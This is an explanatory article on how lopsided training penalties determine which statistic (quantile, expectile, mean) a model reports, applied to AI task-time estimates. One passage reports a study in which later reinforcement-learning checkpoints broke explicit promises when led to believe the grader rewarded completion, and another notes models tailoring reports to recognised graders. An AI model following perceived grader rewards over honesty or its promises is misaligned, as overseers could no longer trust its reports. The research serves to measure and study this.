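# Which statistic a model learns to report when training penalties are lopsided

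## What does a single reported number say about an uncertain belief?

A point forecast is a single number for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, next quarter's economic growth or the hours a repair will take. Statisticians and economists have studied for decades how scoring affects the number a forecaster gives. The same question arises for AI systems, because developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs, and users ask those models how long a job will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to work. If the scoring punishes low estimates more than high ones, training will favour a model that gives high estimates. A reader who takes such an estimate at face value can then draw the wrong conclusion, even when the model has good information about the job.

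### Beliefs and their summaries

On 1 September 2025, the Swiss weather service forecast a temperature of 19.5°C and a 3% chance of rain for the following Sunday in the Alpine village of Anzère. *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) compares these two numbers because they are different kinds of forecast. The rain forecast is complete, since a 3% chance of rain implies a 97% chance of no rain, but the temperature forecast doesn't show how likely other values are, such as 15°C or 24°C. A complete temperature forecast would give a probability distribution over all possible values, for instance a bell curve centred on 19.5°C.

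A belief here is a probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model, it is the distribution that the model's information supports, or the one the model behaves as if it had. A statistic (usually called a "functional" in the technical literature) is a rule that turns a distribution into one number. Examples are the mean, the median, the mode (the peak of the distribution) and the 90% quantile (the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of falling at or below).

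The mean, median and mode of a bell curve coincide, but for many quantities they differ widely. Suppose a model estimates how long a software task will take, and its belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 10 hours and the standard deviation on the log scale is 1, about two thirds of the probability lies between 3.7 and 27 hours, with a long tail of much longer times above. A correct answer to "about how long?" could then be the mode of 3.7 hours (10 × e^−1), the median of 10, the mean of 16.5 (10 × e^0.5) or the 90% quantile of 36.0 (10 × e^1.28).

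This shape is plausible for software work. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) proposes a lognormal model for the ratio of actual to estimated time, and conjectures that developers judge a task's median time well and its mean badly. In his simplest example, a project is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. An estimate of one week matches the median but is below the mean of 1.17 weeks. The difference matters when a manager adds up estimates. Ten tasks like the 10-hour one have medians that sum to 100 hours, but their expected total is 165 hours.

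A reported estimate can be a median even if nobody chose to report the median. Slides on effort estimation from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, describe the common practice of fitting a regression to the logarithm of effort. Converted back to hours, the fitted value is a geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal distribution. According to the slides, a single estimate is fine as long as the estimator also says where it lies on the distribution.

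### Penalties and best reports

A penalty, or loss, is the cost that someone assigns to a report once the outcome is in; a reward is a penalty with the sign reversed. Write S(x, y) for the penalty on report x when the outcome turns out to be y. The expected penalty of x is the average of S(x, Y) over all the outcomes Y, weighted by their probabilities under the belief. The best report, which decision theorists call the Bayes act, is the x that makes this average smallest:

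best report = arg min over x of E[S(x, Y)], with Y distributed according to the belief.

Two common penalties are the absolute error, |x − y|, and the squared error, (x − y)². Their expected values for the 10-hour task are as follows.

| Report (hours) | Statistic | Chance the task takes no longer | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | mode | 16% | 13.2 | 631 |
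| 10.0 | median | 50% | 11.3 | 509 |
| 16.5 | mean | 69% | 12.6 | 467 |
| 36.0 | 90% quantile | 90% | 25.2 | 849 |

The median minimizes average absolute error and the mean minimizes average squared error, for any belief in which both averages are finite. If the penalty for each hour of underestimate is nine times the penalty for each hour of overestimate, the best report becomes 36.0 hours.

A penalty elicits a statistic if that statistic is the unique best report for every belief in some agreed class. Forecasting researchers call such a penalty strictly consistent for the statistic, and they call a statistic elicitable if at least one penalty elicits it. Some statistics, such as the mode of a continuous quantity, are not elicitable. Eliciting a statistic reveals only that one feature of the belief. Under absolute error, a model whose belief puts the task almost certainly between 9 and 11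 hours may report 10. The model with the lognormal belief will also report 10, even though 36 hours is plausible under that belief.

A belief is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and outcomes fall at or below her 90% quantiles 90% of the time. Pretraining fits a language model's next-word probabilities to text by maximum likelihood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this method leads towards calibration and that pretrained models show forms of it.

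Calibrated beliefs can still produce reports that look biased. If a project manager reads a long run of 90% quantiles as medians, he will see nine in ten tasks finish early and wrongly conclude that the estimator is pessimistic. Calibration also requires little knowledge. An estimator who knows only how long tasks take in general can give the same distribution for every task and be calibrated over the whole run.

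### How an ignorant forecaster can win

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly scoring can go wrong when nobody has specified which summary forecasters should report. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and had three forecasters predict each day's value one day ahead. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day, averaging 1. The statistician knows the day's variance, which is also the mean of her belief about the price, and reports it. The optimist reports 5 every day, and the pessimist reports 0.05.

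Gneiting scored them on squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the error divided by the outcome) and relative error (the error divided by the report). Lower scores are better on all four. The last row shows a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who has the statistician's information and also knows the penalty in advance.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
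|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who uses no information, beats her on absolute error and, by a factor of eighteen, on percentage error. The optimist beats her on relative error. The margin on absolute error is small, but Ziegel reran the simulation and found the same order, 0.94 against 0.95.

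A squared normal variable falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so the statistician, who reports the mean, is too high on most days. Her absolute error is therefore slightly larger than that of the uninformed pessimist. Her information is still valuable. Mr. Bayes uses it to report the median, 0.455 times the variance, which reduces the absolute error to 0.86. For relative error he reports 2.366 times the variance, because a larger report also increases the number the error is divided by.

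Percentage error becomes extremely large when the outcome is very close to zero, and in this simulation a smaller positive report always has a lower expected penalty. Gneiting therefore has Mr. Bayes report 0.0000000001 every day, which is nearly the ideal answer under that penalty but carries no information about the asset. Businesses have nonetheless favoured percentage error. In three surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

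His remedy is to do one of two things before anyone forecasts. The person asking can disclose the penalty and let the forecaster work out the best report, or she can name the statistic she wants and score the answers with a penalty that elicits it. In 1985, the meteorologists Murphy and Daan called a request for a particular statistic a "directive". If the directive had been to report the mean, squared error would have been a suitable penalty, and it ranks the statistician ahead of both her uninformed rivals.

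People who ask for forecasts seldom say which statistic they want. Engelberg, Manski and Williams made this complaint in 2009 about predictions of profits, growth and temperature, in a passage that Gneiting quotes. Users often presume that a forecaster has given the mean of her belief, but she has been asked only for her "best prediction", without being told what "best" means. Some forecasters may answer with means and others with medians or modes, and those who see one direction of error as worse may answer with quantiles. Two forecasters can therefore report different numbers even when they believe the same thing.

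Computer models can have the same ambiguity. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019) observe in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* that several people may tune a weather model over the years until its output looks right to them, without writing down what "right" meant. The output still summarizes some predictive distribution, but its users do not know which summary it is.

### Announced and trained-in penalties

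Mr. Bayes hears the penalty and then does the calculation. A student who learns that wrong answers lose marks does much the same, and leaves more questions blank. Kalai and colleagues point out that tests of language models have traditionally applied error penalties only during scoring, so the model isn't shown them. They propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. One rule gives 75% credit for abstaining, so answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

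A penalty can also affect a model's reports without appearing in any prompt. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples outputs from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If this works well, the model learns to give the report that scores best under the training penalty, and it may keep doing so after training, when the penalty no longer applies.

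The penalty stated in a prompt can therefore differ from the one a model was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained with TruthRL, an earlier method that awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Under that scheme, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. When the researchers raised the accuracy target stated in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate hardly changed. A model trained with their own method, which varied the stated target and the penalty together during training, did respond to the target. Over the same range, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

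Under both sorts of penalty, the same mathematics identifies the report that minimises the expected penalty, but it does not show how a system comes to produce that report. A trained model need not represent the penalty at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward. In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and moving trash but does not automatically make it want button presses. He adds that selecting for something need not produce systems that pursue it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that mostly pursue other things. His essay concerns policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model's behaviour directly in proportion to reward,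 and he says he had not yet analysed how prior training on text changes the argument. This gap matters for language models, which are trained on plenty of writing about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

This distinction matters in practice to an overseer. Two models trained with a penalty nine times heavier for underestimates might both report 36.0 hours for the 10-hour task. The overseer then announces that overestimates and underestimates will be penalized equally. If the first model adjusts its answers to the grader's apparent preferences, its report should drop to 10. If training merely gave the second a habit of estimating high, its report will stay near 36. The overseer could not have distinguished the models by their estimates before the announcement, because those were identical.

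*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour follows. The researchers fine-tune two copies of one model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader, then give both copies the same task. They tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model, without the safety training. One task forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This suggests that some models increasingly follow what they believe the grader rewards as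 training proceeds, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the experiment measured promises and coding style, not numerical estimates.

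## Why does a lopsided linear penalty elicit a quantile?

With underestimates penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, the best report for the 10-hour task was 36.0 hours. To see why, let a be the cost of each hour by which the outcome exceeds the report, and b the cost of each hour by which it falls short:

S(x, y) = a(y − x) if y > x, and b(x − y) if y ≤ x.

Machine-learning researchers usually call this penalty pinball loss, and economists call it linlin loss. For any belief with a finite mean, the report that minimizes the expected loss is the quantile at level a/(a + b).

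### The value of one more hour

Write F(x) for the probability, under the belief, that the outcome is at most x. Suppose a model is about to report x and considers a slightly higher number. If the task takes longer than x, which has probability 1 − F(x), the higher report saves a for each hour added. If the task takes no longer than x, which has probability F(x), the higher report costs an extra b per hour. The expected penalty therefore changes at the rate

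bF(x) − a(1 − F(x)) = (a + b)F(x) − a.

For very low reports, F(x) is near 0 and this rate is negative, so raising the report lowers the expected penalty. F(x) never decreases as x rises, so the rate can change sign only once, from negative to positive. The expected penalty is lowest where the rate is zero, at F(x) = a/(a + b).

With a = 9 and b = 1, raising a report of 10 hours reduces the expected penalty for underestimates by 4.5 per added hour and increases the expected penalty for overestimates by 0.5. At 20 hours, the reduction is 2.2 and the increase is 0.76. At 36.0 hours both are 0.9, and at 50 hours the increase is about twice the reduction.

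The table gives the best report for the 10-hour task and for a more predictable task, which has the same median but a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale instead of 1.

| Cost of underestimates to overestimates | Quantile level | Best report, 10-hour task | Best report, predictable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | 10% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3:1 | 75% | 19.6 | 11.4 |
| 9:1 | 90% | 36.0 | 12.9 |

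The mean of the 10-hour task, 16.5 hours, is also its 69% quantile, so an overseer who sees a report of 16.5 hours can't tell whether training used squared error or a lopsided linear penalty of about 2.2 to 1. The overseer could tell from the report on the predictable task, which would be 10.2 hours under squared error and 11.1 hours under the lopsided penalty.

*Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) gives a formula for how far a wrong report raises the expected penalty above its minimum. The increase is proportional to the area between F and the target level, from the report to the quantile. With a nine-to-one penalty, the expected penalty is 47.7 at the quantile (36.0 hours), 63.1 at the mean and 82.2 at the median. The area is tiny near the quantile, so a report of 30 hours has an expected penalty of 48.7, only 2% above the minimum. The penalty therefore does little to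 push a learner from 30 to 36.

### Newspapers and regressions

In operations research this calculation solves the newsvendor problem, which Francis Edgeworth studied in 1888 as a bank's decision about how much cash to hold. A vendor buys newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. If a copy costs her $1 and sells for $4, and unsold copies are worthless, she loses $3 of profit for each copy she is short and $1 for each copy left over. She should therefore stock the 75% quantile of demand. Her order is clearly not the number of customers she expects, but people can easily mistake a model's estimate for an expected value.

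The vendor seldom knows the distribution of demand. Chen and Ma analyse the rule of ordering the matching quantile of past demand. With n observations, the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n if demand near that quantile is neither too sparse nor lumpy, but only to 1/√n in the worst case. High quantiles need more data because few observations lie above them. At 95% confidence, Chen and Ma's guarantee for arbitrary distributions with a bounded mean requires at least 30 observations for the median and 738 for the 90% quantile.

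Statisticians use the same penalty in quantile regression, which fits models that predict a quantile from other information. Koenker and Bassett introduced the method in 1978. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents it as an extension of least squares and applies it to chief executives' pay, food spending and babies' birth weights. Ordinary least squares estimates the mean outcome for given inputs, whereas quantile regression weights the absolute errors unequally to estimate a chosen quantile.

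A learner can reach the quantile without representing a distribution. Suppose that after each task a training program raises the estimate by nine small steps if the task ran over and lowers it by one step if the task finished early. The estimate stops drifting when early finishes are nine times as common as overruns, which happens at the 90% quantile.

Learning the right quantile from a lopsided penalty depends on seeing the true outcomes. A shop that stocked 50 items and sold all 50 knows only that demand was at least 50, and if it records 50 as the demand, it will learn to order too little. In *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*, van der Haar, Willems and colleagues (2026) propose an adjusted quantile loss that uses the known stock levels to correct for this. They note that the upper quantiles of demand are the most likely to be hidden. Task estimates could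 go wrong in the same way. If a trainer stopped any job that reached 24 hours and recorded its length as 24, a model trained with nine-to-one penalties would learn to report 24 hours for the 10-hour task instead of 36.

### Bias grows with uncertainty

The cost ratio fixes the quantile level, but the distance from the middle of the belief to that quantile depends on the spread. Nine-to-one costs add 26 hours to the median of the 10-hour task and only 2.9 hours to that of the predictable one. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive

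best report = μ + zσ,

where z is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at level a/(a + b). It is 0.67 for three-to-one costs and 1.28 for nine-to-one costs.

Clive Granger showed in 1969 that the best forecast is the mean plus a constant if beliefs are normally distributed and always equally uncertain. Christoffersen and Diebold studied uncertainty that changes over time, as in financial markets. They compared the best report with two simpler ones, the plain mean and the mean plus a constant suited to the long-run level of uncertainty. The constant is right only when uncertainty is at that level. In calm periods, the constant overshoots so far that the plain mean does better. With nine-to-one penalties, their formulas imply that this happens when σ falls below about a third of its long-run value.

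An overseer who tries to remove the bias by subtracting a constant faces the same problem. Suppose a model is trained with nine-to-one penalties, and its forecasts for two jobs both have a mean of 100 hours, with standard deviations of 5 and 30 hours. It reports 106.4 and 138.4. The average shift is 22.4 hours, and subtracting it from both reports leaves 84 and 116 for two jobs with the same expected length.

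Even the order of the reports can mislead. If the predictable task had a median of 20 hours instead of 10, its 90% quantile would be 25.8 hours, still well below the 36.0 reported for the other task, whose median is 10 hours. A manager who schedules by these estimates would treat the second task as the bigger job, though it typically takes half as long. That order is right for some purposes, such as promising a delivery date, but wrong for working out how many jobs a team can finish in a year.

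### Outcomes beyond the quantile

If any time the 10-hour task took beyond 36 hours were multiplied by ten, a 40-hour job would become a 76-hour job. The mean would rise from 16.5 to 41.8 hours, and the average length of the longest tenth of jobs would rise from 64 to 317 hours. Under a nine-to-one penalty, the best report would still be 36.0 hours, because the task would still have a 90% chance of taking 36 hours or less.

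The longer overruns do raise the expected penalty at the best report, from 48 to 276, but no change in the report would avoid the increase. Adding an hour to the estimate reduces the penalty by 9 whether the job overruns by two hours or by two hundred, so the best report depends only on the chance of an overrun.

Heavier penalties for underestimates can therefore raise a model's estimates without making them informative about disasters. In finance, quantiles of losses are called "value-at-risk", and they too don't reflect how large the losses beyond them are. Gneiting discusses a popular alternative, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome in the tail beyond the quantile. For the 10-hour task, that would be 64 hours before the change and 317 after.

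### Jumps and ties

The derivation requires a report x that satisfies F(x) = a/(a + b) exactly. When only a few outcomes are possible, F rises in steps and may skip that level. The best report is then the smallest outcome at which F exceeds it. For whole-number demand, *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the equivalent rule of ordering the smallest quantity at which one more unit would not reduce the expected cost.

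Bernhardsson's project is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, so F is one third, two thirds and 1 at those durations. The best report is one week for every penalty ratio between 1:2 and 2:1, and two weeks for every ratio above 2:1. Ratios of 3:1 and 9:1 therefore both give two weeks, and an overseer could not infer the ratio from the report.

At exactly 2:1, F equals the required level from one week up to two, and every report in that range is equally good. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, therefore define a quantile as an interval, which is usually a single point. Chen and Ma break ties by taking the smallest value.

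Small changes in belief can also produce large changes in the report. A repair might take 2 hours if the fault is simple and 30 if it isn't. Under a nine-to-one penalty, a model that gives the simple fault an 89% chance should report 30 hours, and at 91% it should report 2 hours. A yes-or-no event scored this way has the same problem, because the best report is normally 0 or 1 rather than a probability.

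### Graders who disagree

Suppose half of the graders penalise each hour of underestimate by 9 and each hour of overestimate by 1, the other half penalise both by 1, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind will score the answer. Training then minimises the average penalty across both groups. This average is 5 per hour of underestimate and 1 per hour of overestimate, so the best report is the quantile at level 5/6, or 83%. For the 10-hour task this is 26.3 hours, although the best report would be 36.0 hours for the first group alone and 10 for the second.

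The result depends on the scale of each grader's penalties. If each grader's two penalties must add up to 1, the harsher group uses 0.9 and 0.1 and the even-handed group uses 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the best report is the 70% quantile, 16.9 hours, and 70% is the average of the two groups' levels, 90% and 50%. When the totals differ, graders with larger totals have more influence. If the model can recognise the graders, perhaps from the wording of the prompt, it can do better by reporting 36.0 hours to the harsher group and 10 to the even-handed group.

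Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's inputs. Their example is a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which standard applied. They show that if raters give numerical scores and the reward model fits them by least squares, it learns the average score over the hidden context.

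Averaging fails, however, when graders only say which of two answers they prefer. Developers commonly fit a reward model to such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of graders slightly prefer an estimate of 10 hours to one of 36, and the other 40% strongly prefer 36. If these are the only two answers, the comparisons favour 10 hours however strongly the minority feels, whereas averaged penalties could favour 36.

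The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real training has few comparisons per prompt and must generalise across prompts, which obscures the voting rule. The language model's behaviour before this training also affects how far its answers move. The averaged quantile level is therefore a prediction for graders who apply numerical penalties, and may not hold for graders who choose the better answer.

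### Changing the scale

A grader need not measure errors in hours. She might use the logarithm of hours, so that estimating 10 hours for a 20-hour job costs as much as estimating 100 for a 200-hour job. In general she can apply any increasing function g to both the report and the outcome:

S(x, y) = a(g(y) − g(x)) if y > x, and b(g(x) − g(y)) if y ≤ x.

Penalties of this form are called generalised piecewise linear. An increasing function keeps outcomes in the same order, so the chance that the outcome falls at or below the report is the same on both scales. The best report is therefore still the quantile at level a/(a + b). With nine-to-one penalties in log hours, the best report for the 10-hour task is still 36.0 hours. Under squared error, by contrast, switching to a log scale moves the best report from the mean to the median, as in regressions on the logarithm of effort.

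In his slides for the talk *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, Gneiting considers a forecaster who predicts wind speed for a wind farm. Power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed until the turbines reach their limit. If the forecast is too low, the operator sells surplus energy at a loss, and if it is too high, he must buy the shortfall on the spot market. The losses are far from linear in wind speed, but the ratio of the two energy costs still determines which quantile of wind speed to forecast.

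Conversely, a penalty whose best report is a given quantile for every belief must be generalised piecewise linear. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) reviews proofs of this result, which assumes that a perfect report incurs no penalty and that the penalty varies smoothly with the report except where the report equals the outcome. Matching the quantile for a single belief is not enough, since squared error also gave the 69% quantile for one.

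Ehm and colleagues show that each member of this family is a weighted sum of penalties for bets on whether the outcome will exceed some threshold. Suppose a bettor can stake 10 cents for a $1 payout if the 10-hour task takes longer than a stated number of hours. The bet is worth taking if the chance of a payout is above 10%, so she should accept for thresholds below her 90% quantile, 36.0 hours, and refuse for those above it. The ordinary lopsided linear penalty gives every threshold equal weight. A different g gives some thresholds more weight than others, but doesn't change which bets she should accept.

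An overseer who knows a model's beliefs could therefore infer the penalty ratio from its reports, but not g. *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions* (Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz, 2019) proves that this remains true even if forecasters may report only possible outcomes, such as whole numbers of customers. Under that restriction, penalties that would otherwise all elicit the mean can lead to different reports, because the mean may not be an allowed answer, whereas a quantile can always be chosen from the possible outcomes.

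The choice of g can still matter for a forecaster with imperfect information. Lieli and colleagues cite work by Andrew Patton showing that two forecasters may rank differently under different penalties for the same quantile when their models are wrong, when each has information the other lacks, or when they have learned from too little data. Compared with a scale in hours, a log scale gives relatively more weight to errors on short jobs. Two imperfect models, one trained on each scale with the same nine-to-one ratio, could therefore report different numbers for the same job.

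## Which statistics do other penalties elicit?

The method that produced the quantile works for many other penalties. It averages the slope of the penalty with respect to the report over the belief, then finds the report at which that average is zero. This report minimizes the expected penalty if the expected penalty falls up to that point and rises after it. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to penalties with two factors, one for the size of an error and one that can depend on its direction. Quantiles and the mean are special cases.

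The table gives results for the 10-hour task, which has a median of 10 hours and a mean of 16.5.

| Penalty | Best report | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, underestimates cost 3 times as much | 75% quantile | 19.6 |
| Squared, underestimates cost 3 times as much | expectile | 25.1 |
| Squared up to 10 hours of error, linear beyond | Huber mean | 11.5 |
| Exponential for underestimates (LINEX) | mean plus a multiple of the variance, if the belief is normal | none |
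| Error divided by outcome | median, with short jobs weighted up | 3.7 |
| Error divided by report | median, with long jobs weighted up | 27.2 |
| Absolute error, ten times heavier for jobs over 36 hours | median of the reweighted belief | 37.1 |
| No penalty within 1 hour, fixed penalty otherwise | middle of the likeliest two-hour window | 3.8 |
| No penalty within a factor of 2, fixed penalty otherwise | middle of the likeliest window on a log scale | 10.0 |
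| QLIKE, an uneven penalty from the Bregman family | mean | 16.5 |

### Unequal squared errors

Suppose a grader squares each error, then multiplies it by a if the report was too low and by b if it was too high. Setting the average slope to zero gives

a × E[max(Y − x, 0)] = b × E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The solution x is an expectile, a statistic that Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. An expectile balances the average sizes of the two kinds of error, rather than their chances as a quantile does. For a report of 25.1 hours, the 10-hour task runs over by 4.3 hours on average (counting early finishes as zero) and under by 12.9, three times as much.

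A three-to-one penalty on squared error gives a higher report (an expectile) than a three-to-one penalty on linear error (a quantile) here only because the belief has a long upper tail. For the predictable task, the expectile is 11.1 hours, lower than the quantile of 11.4.

Expectiles also depend on the size of the worst overruns. Suppose again that every hour the 10-hour task took beyond 36 became ten hours. The 75% quantile would stay at 19.6, but the three-to-one expectile would rise from 25.1 to about 89. An overseer who wants a model's estimates to reflect the size of the worst overruns could therefore penalize squared errors unequally, but the estimates would then depend on the part of the model's belief that is hardest to learn.

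Expectiles are also safer to add up than quantiles. Suppose each of two independent repairs has an 8% chance of taking 30 hours and otherwise takes 2. The 90% quantile is 2 hours for each repair, which adds up to 4, but it is 32 hours for the total, because there is a 15% chance that at least one repair takes 30 hours. The nine-to-one expectile is 14.3 hours for each repair, which adds up to 28.6, and 22.1 hours for the total. Finance researchers want a measure of risk to be "coherent", which requires, among other things, that the risk of a combination never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. Ince and colleagues note that every coherent measure that some penalty elicits is an expectile.

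A grader can also penalize small and large errors differently. Huber loss squares errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. The report that minimizes its expected value lies between the median and the mean. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperature forecasts. The bureau had no policy on which statistic its forecasters should report, so a team chose the penalty by asking which errors the public would mind more, and the penalty then determined the statistic. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. It also preferred an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error, because 9² = 81 is more than 8² + 4² = 80. Huber loss with a threshold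 of 3°C fits both preferences.

### Exponential penalties

The linear-exponential penalty, or LINEX, dates from a 1974 paper by Hal Varian on real estate assessment:

S(x, y) = exp(k(y − x)) − k(y − x) − 1.

If k is positive, the penalty grows exponentially with the size of an underestimate and roughly linearly with the size of an overestimate. With k = 0.05 per hour, the penalty for an estimate 10 hours too low is 1.4 times the penalty for one 10 hours too high. For errors of 100 hours, the ratio is 36.

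The average slope is zero when E[exp(k(Y − x))] = 1, so the best report is log(E[exp(kY)])/k. For a normal belief, Christoffersen and Diebold show that this equals

μ + (k/2)σ².

The shift above the mean is proportional to the variance, whereas under a lopsided linear penalty it is proportional to the standard deviation. For the two earlier jobs, with means of 100 hours and standard deviations of 5 and 30, the best reports at k = 0.05 are 100.6 and 122.5 hours. A standard deviation six times as large therefore produces a shift 36 times as large.

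The 10-hour task has no best report under this penalty. The tail of a lognormal belief is so long that E[exp(kY)] is infinite for every positive k, so every report has an infinite expected penalty. In training, the average penalty over a finite set of jobs would be finite, but the longest job would account for most of it. At k = 0.05, reporting 20 hours for a job that takes 300 gives a penalty of about 1.2 million, compared with 0.15 for a 10-hour underestimate.

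Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016), in *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, ran into this problem when predicting how long translators would need to correct machine translations. They trained models to predict a distribution of correction time per word, then calculated a separate report for each penalty, which avoids retraining when the penalty changes. For one language pair, a LINEX penalty with k = 0.75 reached values on the order of ten million, so they reduced k to 0.25.

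They also compared a standard model, which used a normal distribution and so gave some probability to negative times, with models that allowed only positive times. The positive-only models generally did better under lopsided linear penalties but consistently worse when LINEX penalized underestimates exponentially. Beck and colleagues suspected that these models had too little variance to raise the estimates enough. Another possible reason is that the researchers used the mean-plus-variance formula for LINEX, which is exact only for normal distributions, while the quantile rule for linear penalties doesn't assume normality.

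### Weighting by what happened

Graders may give some outcomes more weight than others, for instance by counting errors on serious incidents several times over. This changes the best report even if the grader treats over- and underestimates alike. Gneiting proves that if a penalty S(x, y) elicits some statistic, then w(y)S(x, y), where the weight w depends only on the outcome, elicits the same statistic of a tilted belief. The tilted belief is the original belief with each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The rule holds because averaging the weighted penalty over the original belief is the same, up to a constant factor, as averaging the unweighted penalty over the tilted one.

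Suppose a grader uses absolute error but multiplies it by ten for jobs that take more than 36 hours. Under the belief for the 10-hour task, the chance of the job taking that long is 10%. The tenfold weight tilts that chance to 53%, which raises the best report from 10 hours to 37.1. A nine-to-one lopsided penalty gives nearly the same report, 36.0 hours. Class-weighted scores for event probabilities tilt beliefs in the same way.

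Percentage error is also a weighted penalty, since dividing the absolute error by the outcome y gives each job a weight of 1/y. The best report is the median of the belief after reweighting it towards short jobs, which for the 10-hour task is 3.7 hours. Relative error divides by the report x instead. It equals y × |1/x − 1/y|, which is an absolute error on the scale of 1/y with a weight of y. The change of scale does not affect the median, but the weight favours long jobs and raises the best report to 27.2 hours. If the grader squares these two errors, the best reports become 2.2 and 44.8 hours. These four reasonable ways to score errors in per cent therefore give best reports that differ by up to a factor of twenty.

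According to Gneiting, the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by several measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. The staff could not design estimates to minimise both, because a different statistic minimises each one.

The most extreme weighting ignores ordinary outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that the public does this when it judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, which makes always predicting calamity a good strategy. In the paper's simulation, a skilled forecaster reports the mean of a well-informed belief, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that mean. Over all 10,000 cases, the skilled forecaster's average absolute error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an average error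 of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the skilled forecaster.

An overseer who investigated only the jobs that ran past 36 hours would create the same incentive. Under absolute error, the best report for the 10-hour task would be 51.8 hours, the median length of the investigated jobs.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes when forecasters give single numbers, and recommended asking for whole distributions. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes weighting parts of the scale instead of outcomes. A grader could penalise each hour of error below the 36-hour mark by one unit and each hour above it by ten. A report of 30 hours for a 50-hour job would have 6 hours of error at the low rate and 14 at the high rate. This penalty is absolute error after an increasing change of scale, so the best report for the 10-hour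 task is still the median, 10 hours.

### Credit for being close

Some graders give full credit to an answer within a fixed tolerance of the true value and none otherwise. The best report is then the middle of the tolerance window most likely to contain the true value. For the 10-hour task, with a tolerance of one hour either way, this is 3.8 hours, close to the mode of 3.7. A narrower tolerance would bring the best report closer to the mode, although no penalty elicits the mode of a continuous quantity exactly. A model that reported 3.8 hours would earn credit 13% of the time, compared with 8% for reporting the median, but the task would take longer than 3.8 hours five times out of six.

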